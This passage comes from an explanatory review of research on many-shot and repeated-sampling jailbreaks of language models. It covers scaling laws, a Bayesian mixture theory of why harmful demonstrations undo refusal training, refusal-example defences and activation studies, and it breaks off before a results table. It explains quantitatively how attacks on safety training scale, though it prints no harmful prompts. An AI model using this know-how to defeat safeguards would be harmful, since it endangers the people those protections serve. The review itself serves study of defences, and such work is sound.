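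where $P$ is the number of requests and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that have not. If $b$ were 0.3, for example, it would take ten times as many attempts to halve that share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both patterns can be true. They reanalysed the 2024 data, which covered 159 HarmBench requests and included Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models. Each request followed the exponential curve, but the requests varied widely in difficulty. If half the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.01% chance, the average success rate after 100 attempts is about 50%, because nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded. After 1,000 attempts it is still only about 55%, because only about 10% of the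 hard requests have succeeded.

A power law requires a particular spread of difficulty across requests. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ when the density of requests with a very small success probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$, and that under mild conditions the reverse also holds. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its results support this explanation. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed attempts, so it had no group of extremely hard requests, and its average rose faster than a power law.

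An extra demonstration changes $p_i$, the probability that a single attempt at request $i$ succeeds, while an extra attempt gives the attacker one more draw at the same $p_i$. The power law in the number of demonstrations describes the probability of a chosen harmful answer. The power law for repeated attempts describes an average over easy and hard requests, and it does not hold for a single request.

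Demonstrations and repeated attempts multiply each other's effect. If demonstrations raise the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to one in a thousand, the attacker needs about 690 attempts instead of 690,000 for an even chance of a harmful answer. But a provider can notice hundreds of near-identical requests and block the account.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied repeated attempts combined with optimized prompts. They write $\Pi_k$ for the average success rate within $k$ attempts and show that, for large $k$, the remaining failure rate behaves as

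$$1-\Pi_k \sim \hat{c}\,\Gamma(\hat{\nu}+1)\,e^{-\hat{\mu}k}\,k^{-\hat{\nu}}$$

The hardest requests determine $\hat{\mu}$, the most important quantity. The upper limit on any request's probability of getting a safe reply is $e^{-\hat{\mu}}$. If some requests are almost certain to get a safe reply, $\hat{\mu}$ is zero and the failure rate falls as a power law. If even the hardest request has a real chance of getting a harmful reply, $\hat{\mu}$ is positive and the failure rate falls exponentially. The other quantities describe how many requests are close to the limit, where $\hat{c}$ is a constant and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial.

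Halder and colleagues saw the change in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on AdvBench. Without an attack, most requests had almost no chance of a harmful reply. Under GCG, the highest probability of a safe reply fell to about 90%. At that level, 50 attempts at even the hardest request would all fail only about 0.5% of the time. A stronger GPT model, which the paper names inconsistently, still followed the slower power law under attack. The paper also derives both patterns from a spin glass, a physics model of disordered magnets, but the formula above doesn't depend on that analogy.

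Neither study tested harmful demonstrations, but the same measurements would help show whether they make a model more willing to comply with every request or only some. If they affect every request, they should raise the chance of success on even the hardest ones, and the average failure rate should fall exponentially with repeated attempts. If they help with only some requests, the hard ones would keep the average failure rate falling as a power law.

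### Evidence on newer models

The direct comparisons between optimized attacks and demonstrations all use models from around 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The repeated-sampling data that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed is only slightly more recent, dating from 2024.

Halder and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, and three older models to compare ways of scoring replies. Searching for refusal phrases gave higher attack success rates than using a language model as judge. The experiment didn't include harmful demonstrations, so the ranking of few-shot and optimization-based attacks on recent models is unknown.

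## A theory of why few examples can be enough

Ten demonstrations can sometimes cancel the effect of refusal training, which is surprising because the training changes a model's weights, while demonstrations only add text to one prompt. Wei and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They propose that refusal training makes the harmful way of answering rare but leaves it in the model, and that each demonstration is evidence that the current conversation is one of the rare harmful ones. Each separate piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the conversation is harmful, so a few demonstrations can be enough even when those odds start very low.

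### The mixture model

The theory treats a language model as a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over whole texts and splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{P} = \lambda\,\mathbb{P}_H + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{P}_S$$

$\mathbb{P}_H$ is a harmful way of answering and $\mathbb{P}_S$ is a safe one. The prior weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $\mathbb{P}_H$ before the prompt contains any demonstrations. Refusal training lowers $\lambda$, but Wei and colleagues don't expect it to reach zero, because natural language is complex and the training text contains toxic material.

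The split applies to a whole conversation, not to each answer separately. Suppose a call centre employs a thousand clerks, one of whom will help with anything while the rest follow the rules. Each caller gets a random clerk for the whole call. Anyone who overhears the clerk explain three crimes in a row will conclude that this is the one who helps with anything, and will expect the fourth answer to be just as bad. If each question went to a new random clerk, the first three answers would not help predict the fourth. The harmful examples in the attacker's prompt act as a forged first part of the call.

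Any probability distribution can be split in two like this, so we learn little from the equation alone. The theory's substantive claims are three assumptions about the parts.

- **Requests are equally likely under both parts.** For any request $q$ and any earlier text $p$, $\mathbb{P}_H(q \mid p) = \mathbb{P}_S(q \mid p)$. Only the answers count as evidence.
- **Each part ignores earlier turns.** For any set of demonstrations $d$, $\mathbb{P}_H(a \mid [d,q]) = \mathbb{P}_H(a \mid q)$, and the same holds for $\mathbb{P}_S$. A purely harmful model would answer a request in the same way whether it came first or tenth.
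- **The parts are distinguishable.** If $a_H$ is the harmful part's most likely answer to a harmful request $q$, then $\ln\frac{\mathbb{P}_H(a_H \mid q)}{\mathbb{P}_S(a_H \mid q)} > \Delta$ for some fixed $\Delta > 0$. In other words, each harmful answer is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times likelier under the harmful part. The mirror image holds for refusals.

### What each demonstration adds

Bayes' rule gives the harmful part's new weight after the model has read a prompt. Let $w_k$ be that weight after $k$ harmful demonstrations $D = [q_1, a_1, \dots, q_k, a_k]$ and a final question $q$. The odds of the harmful part are then

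$$\frac{w_k}{1-w_k} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_H([D,q])}{\mathbb{P}_S([D,q])}$$

The last fraction is a product of one factor for each request and one for each answer. By the first assumption, every request's factor is 1, including that of the final question. The second assumption removes the earlier turns from each answer's factor, and the third puts a lower limit on what remains:

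$$\frac{w_k}{1-w_k} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\mathbb{P}_H(a_i \mid q_i)}{\mathbb{P}_S(a_i \mid q_i)} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}$$

In the formula, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the harmful part by at least $e^{\Delta}$, while refusal training affects only the starting odds.

To turn this into a number of examples, Wei and colleagues score the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. They prove that the model's expected harmfulness comes within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful part's whenever

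$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Few examples can be enough because the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of $1/\lambda$. Making the harmful part ten times rarer adds a fixed number of demonstrations, $\ln 10/\Delta$, rather than multiplying the number by ten.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may also work. The $\ln 2$ term is slack in the proof, because the gap in harmfulness is at most $1-w_k$, which is at most $e^{-k\Delta}/\lambda$, and this gives the same bound without that term.

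### A worked example

The following values are invented, because Wei and colleagues do not estimate $\lambda$ or $\Delta$ for any model. Let $\Delta = 2$, and suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly $e^2$, or about 7.4. The table shows the harmful part's weight for two levels of refusal training.

| Demonstrations | Weight if λ = 0.001 | Weight if λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
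| 2 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |
| 7 | over 99% | 55% |
| 9 | over 99% | 98% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires 5 demonstrations in the first case and 9 in the second. Making the harmful part a thousand times rarer raises the requirement by only four demonstrations.

The weight stays close to zero for a while and then climbs steeply, much as GPT-4's compliance rate did between five and ten demonstrations. On this theory, the first five demonstrations also raised the odds, but from a level too low for the test to detect.

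The theory fits the details less well. If the average demonstration carries the same amount of evidence wherever it comes in the prompt, each one should multiply the odds of compliance by the same factor. On Vicuna, though, the first demonstration raised the odds about as much as the next four combined. Averaging across requests could explain some of the smaller effect of later demonstrations. If the model complies with some requests after one demonstration and with others only after ten, the average compliance rate rises more gradually than the rate for any single request.

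The likely size of $\Delta$ is harder to reconcile with the data. Small differences at each token multiply over a long answer, so a model that always helps ought to be at least a million times more likely to produce a page of criminal advice than one that always refuses. With a multiplier of a million and $\lambda = 0.001$, a single demonstration would raise the harmful part's weight to 99.9%, but in the AdvBench tests one demonstration had little effect.

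Either $\lambda$ is far smaller than the no-attack success rates suggest, or real models respond to each demonstration much more weakly than Bayes' rule would require. The first possibility can't be ruled out. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, write the chance of a harmful answer as

$$P_{\mathrm{js}} = p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,w_k$$

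where $p_h$ and $p_s$ are the chances under the harmful and safe parts. The safe part can make mistakes too, so Vicuna's 1% with no demonstrations may come entirely from $p_s$ and reveal nothing about $\lambda$. The formula also explains how the success rate can level off below 100%, as Vicuna's did at 89%, since it can't rise above $p_h$.

### Refusals against harmful demonstrations

The theorem has a second half, for prompts in which the examples show an assistant refusing. The model's expected harmfulness comes within $\varepsilon$ of the safe part's whenever

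$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

When $\lambda$ is tiny, $\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ is close to zero. With the first set of invented values, the bound falls from 5 examples to 2. Wei and colleagues predict this asymmetry, in which one or two refusals should be enough to make a model safe while an attacker needs more examples. They note that their own defence used only one or two.

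However, the proof covers only prompts whose examples are all refusals, so it doesn't show that two refusals can offset ten harmful answers in the same prompt. A model with $\lambda = 0.001$ is already within 0.001 of the safe part before it processes any examples, so it needs no refusals to get there. The asymmetry comes from this starting point, not from any special strength of refusals.

For a mixed prompt, the three assumptions lead to a different prediction. If every example carries exactly the same amount of evidence, then after $m$ harmful demonstrations and $n$ refusals the odds are

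$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{(m-n)\Delta}$$

Each refusal cancels one harmful demonstration. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 2$, adding two refusals to five harmful demonstrations would lower the harmful part's weight from 96% to 29%. With ten harmful demonstrations, the weight would stay above 99% even after two refusals.

Wei and colleagues tested refusal demonstrations against an attacker's demonstrations on Vicuna. They placed the refusals first, as if the developer had put them there.

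| Refusals | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful demonstrations | 10 harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Two refusals nearly eliminated the effect of one harmful demonstration, but they cut the attack's success rate with ten demonstrations only from 87% to 56%. The claim that one or two refusals restore safety is therefore false for this attack, at least on Vicuna.

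The results don't fit one-for-one cancellation either. If the odds of compliance rose steadily between five and ten harmful demonstrations, Vicuna would have reached 56% compliance at about six demonstrations, so two refusals offset roughly four of the ten. Against five harmful demonstrations, the same two refusals offset less than one. Nearly all of the effect also came from the first refusal. Against ten harmful demonstrations, it divided the odds of compliance by about 4.6, while the second divided them by only 1.1.

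Zhang and colleagues extend the model in a way that removes part of the conflict. They let harmful demonstrations and refusals differ in strength, and add up the evidence on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i - \sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j - \sum_{i<i'}\gamma_{ii'}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the evidence from a harmful demonstration and $\beta_j$ the evidence from a refusal. The last sum penalizes redundancy, so two harmful demonstrations on similar topics count for less than two on different ones. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, one refusal can offset several harmful demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues don't apply the redundancy penalty to refusals. Applying it would explain why Vicuna's second refusal added so little, since refusals tend to resemble one another. It would still not explain why two refusals had much less effect against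 five harmful demonstrations than against ten.

A developer can't keep adding refusals until they outnumber the attacker's examples, because the added refusals can lower the model's performance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, putting eight refusals in every prompt lowered a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average benchmark score from 79.1 to 76.8, and a 2-billion-parameter version's from 59.2 to 56.1. Wei and colleagues found little loss with one or two refusals, and GPT-4's score on a conversation benchmark rose slightly, from 8.89 to 9.24 out of 10.

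Much of the evidence that one or two refusals have a strong effect comes from tests against other jailbreaks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The effect in those tests also varied by model, with two refusals reducing PAIR's success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna.

The position of a refusal example may matter more than the number of refusals. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one fixed refusal example after the final question instead of at the start of the prompt. They report that this greatly reduced the success of many-shot jailbreaking and related attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are newer than Vicuna, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But one refusal at the end apparently outweighed many harmful demonstrations, while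 two refusals at the start didn't outweigh ten. The mixture model can't explain an effect of position, because it gives an example the same effect anywhere in the prompt.

### In-context learning as inference

The theory adapts an older account of ordinary few-shot prompting. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer what kind of document it is reading. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning this way.

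Their starting point is that documents have a hidden theme or structure, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts the next word well has to work out the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt that lists people with their nationalities, the same ability picks out the concept that the examples share. In symbols,

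$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

and as examples accumulate, $p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$ concentrates on the right concept. The jailbreak theory keeps only two concepts, a harmful and a safe way of answering.

Xie and colleagues proved that as the number of examples grows, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one, provided the right concept is distinguishable from the others. It is distinguishable if each example supplies more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples take away. This condition plays the same role as $\Delta > 0$.

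In this theory, a longer example supplies more information. If this is also true of harmful demonstrations, it would help explain why a few long ones worked on Llama 2 in one study while a larger number of short ones failed in another.

Xie and colleagues tested their account on small models trained from scratch on artificial text with five known concepts. The models predicted better with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and also when the prompt used a concept that the training text lacked. If the same holds for chat models, demonstrations can only bring out a behaviour that the model already has. For a behaviour it did not acquire in training, $\lambda = 0$ and no number of demonstrations would produce it. This limit is far from certain, because large models trained on the internet may generalize more than these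 small ones did.

Researchers disagree about whether language models are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner can't expect its next observation to shift its prediction in a particular direction, because it would already have made the shift. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it applies when the order of the examples carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work from the same year in which language models violated this property and researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The Bayesian framework is still used, for example in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which applies it to defences and, like the mixture model, assumes that examples are independent of one another once the concept is fixed.

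### Behaviours that training weakens but does not remove

The theorem itself closely follows an earlier one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, also split a model into a well-behaved and a badly behaved part, and counted sentences instead of demonstrations. They proved that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

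sentences can make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. Here $\alpha$ is the bad part's prior weight, and $\beta$ is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence. They conclude that if training makes a behaviour rare but does not remove it, some prompt can bring it back, and that this prompt need not be very long.

A second theorem shows that when a prompt opens with safety instructions, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. This is closer to the contest on Vicuna than Wei and colleagues' theorem is, because it allows safe and harmful text in the same prompt. It implies that safe text at the start forces the attacker to write a longer prompt but can't stop an attacker who has room for the extra text.

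A third theorem concerns real conversations, in which the model writes its own replies. A well-behaved model will probably refuse at first, and each refusal is evidence for the safe part, so the attacker has to supply more harmful text to compensate. Invented exchanges avoid this because the attacker writes the assistant's replies too. This is a theoretical reason to expect that interfaces that stop users from inserting invented exchanges offer some protection.

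Wolf and colleagues also tried to observe the process in Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they substituted a copy trained to make disagreeable statements. As the original chat model read more of the copy's text, its predictions moved towards the copy's and its own statements became disagreeable. The values they fitted implied that this change would happen after about three sentences, which was close to what they saw. A standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

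This shows the mechanism is plausible, but it is weak evidence about harmful requests. Disagreeable opinions are much milder than instructions for a crime, and refusal training may not target them as strongly. The substitute could also differ from whatever harmful tendencies the original model had.

In the experiment, the estimated evidence per sentence was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model it came from. Refusal training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer while also making it easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so each bad example has more effect. In the worked example, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 raised the bound from 5 demonstrations to 9. If the same training also doubled $\Delta$ from 2 to 4, the bound would drop back to 5 and the model would be no harder to attack than before.

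Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, 2024) fitted a Bayesian curve to Llama 3.1 8B and found that after instruction tuning, the model had a lower prior on harmful behaviour but could learn it from examples just as well.

### Evidence from inside models

Two recent papers looked for signs of the process in models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model under different sets of demonstrations and tested how many clusters best described those activations. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra clusters, so a lower score is better. Two clusters scored best, at 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

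The result is consistent with the model having a harmful mode and a safe mode, but it doesn't establish that these modes exist. If the prompts fall into two broad kinds, the activations could form two clusters simply because the text differs. The test also doesn't check the three assumptions.

Chen and colleagues tracked the activations for a fixed harmful request as they added more harmful demonstrations before it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activations started in the region typical of harmful requests, moved steadily towards the region typical of harmless ones, and had crossed over by 16 demonstrations. This suggests a somewhat different explanation from the mixture model. The network may stop representing the request as harmful, rather than representing it as harmful and answering anyway.

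They explain the drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading harmful demonstrations has nearly the same effect on the activations as training on them would, but without changing the weights. They argue that one refusal can undo a long drift because safety training taught the model to answer many different harmful requests with a narrow range of refusals, so a refusal example produces an unusually strong and focused correction.

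The mathematics is less conclusive than the paper claims. The derivation is an approximation that holds only for small changes, but the attack changes behaviour a lot. The main formula also averages the effect over the demonstrations instead of adding it up. If the demonstrations are all similar, the average doesn't grow with more of them, so the formula needs a further assumption to explain why more demonstrations work better.

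The two accounts could both be right. A Bayesian theory describes how the model's predictions should change, and the network might carry out that change through a process that resembles fine-tuning. In practice, the accounts differ on whether the placement of refusals matters, and Chen and colleagues' results favour a theory in which it does.

### Predictions that experiments can check

Because $\lambda$ and $\Delta$ are unknown, the theory can fit many different success rates. Predictions that hold whatever their values provide a better test.

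**The topic of the demonstrations should not matter.** Answers about fraud should make the model as willing to help with burglary as equally strong answers about burglary would. This prediction depends on the second assumption, which stops the harmful part from adapting to the topics it has seen, and on using a single $\lambda$ for every kind of harm. A model with separate tendencies to help with fraud and with weapons could become more willing to help with one but not the other. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations from a single unrelated topic failed, which is evidence against the prediction.

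**The order of the examples should not matter** either, because the theory multiplies their contributions, and its first two assumptions together make each contribution independent of what came before. There was reason to doubt this before anyone studied harmful demonstrations. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40% in Xie and colleagues' small models, even though the training text came from the kind of mixture their theory describes.

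**Benign demonstrations should have no effect.** If both parts give the same helpful answer to a question about cooking, that answer multiplies the odds by 1. The three assumptions don't guarantee this, because the third covers only harmful requests. We must also assume that the parts differ only in how they treat harmful requests. If instead one part complies with everything and the other is cautious about everything, a helpful cooking answer would be slightly more likely under the first and would help the attacker a little. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* was designed to distinguish these possibilities.

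The theory also predicts that the tenth demonstration will multiply the odds by as much as the first, on average, if demonstrations are drawn at random and each part ignores earlier turns. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead uses a Bayesian model in which belief changes with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so going from 10 to 20 would have only as much effect as going from one to two.

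## Measurements of how compliance grows with the number of examples

Measuring whether the tenth demonstration adds as much as the first requires testing prompts of many lengths. In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested prompts with anywhere from one demonstration to more than two hundred and fitted a curve to the results. They report that the attack on Claude 2.0 failed completely with 5 demonstrations and succeeded consistently with 256.

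### Success rates on Claude 2.0

The harmful requests came from a set of about 10,000, written by a model without safety training and divided into four categories based on AI companies' usage policies. The table shows the share of replies that the judge counted as harmful.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
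| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Every figure is a rounded multiple of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 replies. A result of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

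Most requests about violence still failed in the bottom row, so "consistent success" overstates the result, although the rates were still climbing at that point. Whether 5 demonstrations lead to "complete failure" also depends on the behaviour. In the test of insulting replies to harmless questions, the rate passed 50% with only about 8 demonstrations, but passing 90% took 256.

The team compared models from different companies using yes-or-no questions that test for malign personality traits such as psychopathy. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) adopt the trait. This is weaker evidence about harmful requests, because the attack has to change only one word of the answer, and a model can give that word without helping anyone do anything.

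### The power law

Success rates near zero contain little information, so Anil and colleagues fitted their curve to negative log-likelihood instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\big] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average score of the chosen harmful answers. The symbols on the right are:

- $n$, the number of demonstrations.
- $C$, which sets the height of the curve. Anil and colleagues call this the intercept. If $K = 0$, it is the score with one demonstration.
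- $\alpha$, the exponent, which sets how fast the score falls. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the part of the score above $K$ by $2^{-\alpha}$.
- $K$, the floor that the score approaches as $n$ grows.

If $K = 0$, taking logarithms gives $\log \mathrm{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on log-log axes. A model with a high intercept is hard to attack with few demonstrations, and one with a large exponent $\alpha$ quickly becomes easier to attack as the prompt gets longer.

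A smooth curve can look like a sudden failure, as in this example with invented numbers. Let $K = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and consider one request with one short harmful answer, whose probability is $e^{-\mathrm{NLL}}$.

| Demonstrations | Score if C = 10 | Chance | Score if C = 15 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 15 | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 7.5 | 0.06% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 3.75 | 2% |
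| 64 | 1.25 | 29% | 1.88 | 15% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 225 | 0.67 | 51% | 1 | 37% |

With $C = 10$, going from one demonstration to four makes the harmful answer about 150 times more likely, but a test of 100 such requests would probably find no successes with one demonstration and at most one with four. Going from 16 to 64 makes the answer only 3.5 times more likely but adds about 20 percentage points. A tester would therefore see almost no successes with a few demonstrations and many more with dozens, even though the same formula applies throughout.

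The columns for $C = 15$ show what a higher intercept achieves. Solving the power law for the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given score $L$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L-K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $K = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, raising the intercept $C$ by half multiplies the required $n$ by $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The attack can still reach a 37% chance of compliance, but it needs 225 demonstrations instead of 100.

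The delay depends heavily on the exponent $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, the same increase in $C$ would multiply the number of demonstrations needed by about 58, and that many might not fit in the context window. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They add that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak.

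Measured exponents vary with the kind of answer. For the harmful requests, the plotted scores for Claude 2.0 stay between roughly 400 and 560 from 1 to 64 demonstrations. If $K = 0$, this implies an exponent of about 0.1 at most. The curve looks shallow because the score is a sum over every token of a long answer, but a fall from 500 to 450 makes that exact answer $e^{50}$ times more likely. For the yes-or-no personality questions, the plotted scale runs from about 10 down to 0.0001, so an exponent measured on one kind of test can't be used to predict results on the other.

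### A possible source of the curve

Anil and colleagues found similar power-law curves outside jailbreaks when they gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six ordinary benchmarks, including trivia and common-sense questions. This suggests that the attack relies on general in-context learning. If so, it would be difficult to prevent the attack without damaging in-context learning.

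They also give a simplified model of how a network could produce such a curve. In this model, an attention head averages information from all the demonstrations and passes the result to the part of the network that answers the final question. The average becomes more stable as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with a gap proportional to $1/n$, a power law with an exponent of 1.

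This derivation helps explain the general shape, but not why the exponent differs between models. It also relies on two approximations, the central limit theorem and a Taylor expansion, that are accurate only when $n$ is large, so it provides little information about a prompt with five demonstrations.

### What changes the intercept and the exponent

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations. Neither kind of training lowered the exponent, and the floor $K$ barely changed.

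The team checked whether reinforcement learning had raised the intercept by changing the model's temperature, which controls how strongly it favours its most likely words. Adjusting the temperature lowered the intercept by much less than it had risen during training, so temperature was not the main cause.

The result implies that more training of the same kind would force attackers to write longer prompts but would not stop them. However, the plots behind it cover only a few dozen demonstrations, so the claim about much longer prompts assumes that the curves continue in the same way.

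The content and layout of the demonstrations also affected the intercept more than the exponent. The four categories of harmful request had similar exponents despite their very different subjects. Changing the speaker labels changed the intercept but left the exponent about the same.

Among models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, the larger ones tended to have larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of a harmful answer. Larger models are often better at learning from examples, and that ability apparently extends to harmful ones. The paper labels the sizes only from "tiny" to "huge", so nobody outside Anthropic can use this result to estimate the exponent of another model.

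### The effect of topic

The mixture theory predicts that the topic of the demonstrations does not matter. Anil and colleagues tested this with final questions about deception. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed, while demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception.

The second result partly supports the theory, because the model's compliance extended to a category missing from the prompt. However, deception seems to have been a favourable case. Across the four categories, leaving out the target category usually weakened the attack, though adding demonstrations still strengthened it.

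The failure of the narrow demonstrations is harder to reconcile with the theory. Zhang and colleagues' proposed redundancy penalty would explain part of it, because a prompt that covers only discrimination is repetitive.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. Demonstrations about discrimination are just as repetitive when the final question is also about discrimination, yet the attack then succeeded 68% of the time with 205 demonstrations. They evidently changed the model's behaviour, but the change didn't carry over to questions about deception.

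A mixture with more than two parts could account for this. For example, one part might produce discriminatory content but refuse other harmful requests, while another complies with any request. Demonstrations about discrimination fit both parts, so they do little to increase the weight of the second relative to the first. Demonstrations from several categories fit only the second. This explanation is still Bayesian, but it no longer assumes a single prior weight $\lambda$ for all kinds of harm.

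The form of the answers may also matter. The sample answer about discrimination argues for a prejudiced opinion, whereas the samples from the other categories list steps to follow. A model could learn to argue for bad opinions without becoming more willing to give instructions. Anil and colleagues report the same general pattern for most categories they tested, which makes it less likely that this difference in form explains everything.

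### A Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues derived a different curve from the assumption that a model uses Bayes' rule to work out which task the examples represent. With two possible tasks, the probability of the next example after $n$ demonstrations is

$$p_n = w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)P^-, \qquad \frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\kappa n}$$

Here $P^+$ is the probability of an example if the model is doing the demonstrated task, and $P^-$ is its probability otherwise. The priors $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the weights of the two possibilities before any demonstrations, and $w_n$ is the updated weight of the demonstrated task. The efficiency $\kappa$ controls how much each demonstration counts. Arora and colleagues write it as $K$, but it is unrelated to the floor in the power law.

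This is the mixture model again, with $\rho^+$ in place of $\lambda$. The main addition is $\kappa$, which lets a demonstration count for more or less than it would under Bayes' rule. A low $\kappa$ could explain why one long harmful answer isn't enough to make a model treat the conversation as harmful. However, if $\kappa$ is fitted freely, the curve no longer strictly tests whether the model follows Bayes' rule.

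Arora and colleagues first tested the curve on small models trained on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues had used. The text came in equal amounts from five random sources with different statistical patterns, so the researchers knew that the true priors were equal. The priors they recovered from the fitted curves were noisy but roughly equal. Longer examples also gave a higher $\kappa$, which fits the idea that a long demonstration teaches a model more than a short one.

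They then fine-tuned the models to favour one source and suppress the other four, as a stand-in for safety training. Finally, they put examples from a suppressed source in the prompt to see whether the models would start imitating that source again.

After a small amount of fine-tuning, the priors had shifted strongly towards the favoured source, but the models retained the patterns of the others, so enough examples could bring a suppressed behaviour back. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged what the models had learned about the suppressed sources, and larger models needed more of it before the suppression held. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, gave somewhat different results. It changed more of what the models had learned and even made text from the favoured source less likely.

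These experiments suggest that enough fine-tuning can affect how well a model relearns a behaviour, which would limit Anil and colleagues' finding that training moves only the intercept. Arora and colleagues suggest that real safety training may be too small relative to pretraining to have this effect. Their result for Llama 3.1 8B fits this, since a lower prior with equally good learning corresponds to a higher intercept with an unchanged exponent. But the artificial sources were only statistical patterns, which a small model can probably forget more easily than a large model can forget how to describe a crime.

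**How well the curve fits.** The comparison included the power law, a bounded version of it that Anil and colleagues had proposed, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The table gives each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better.

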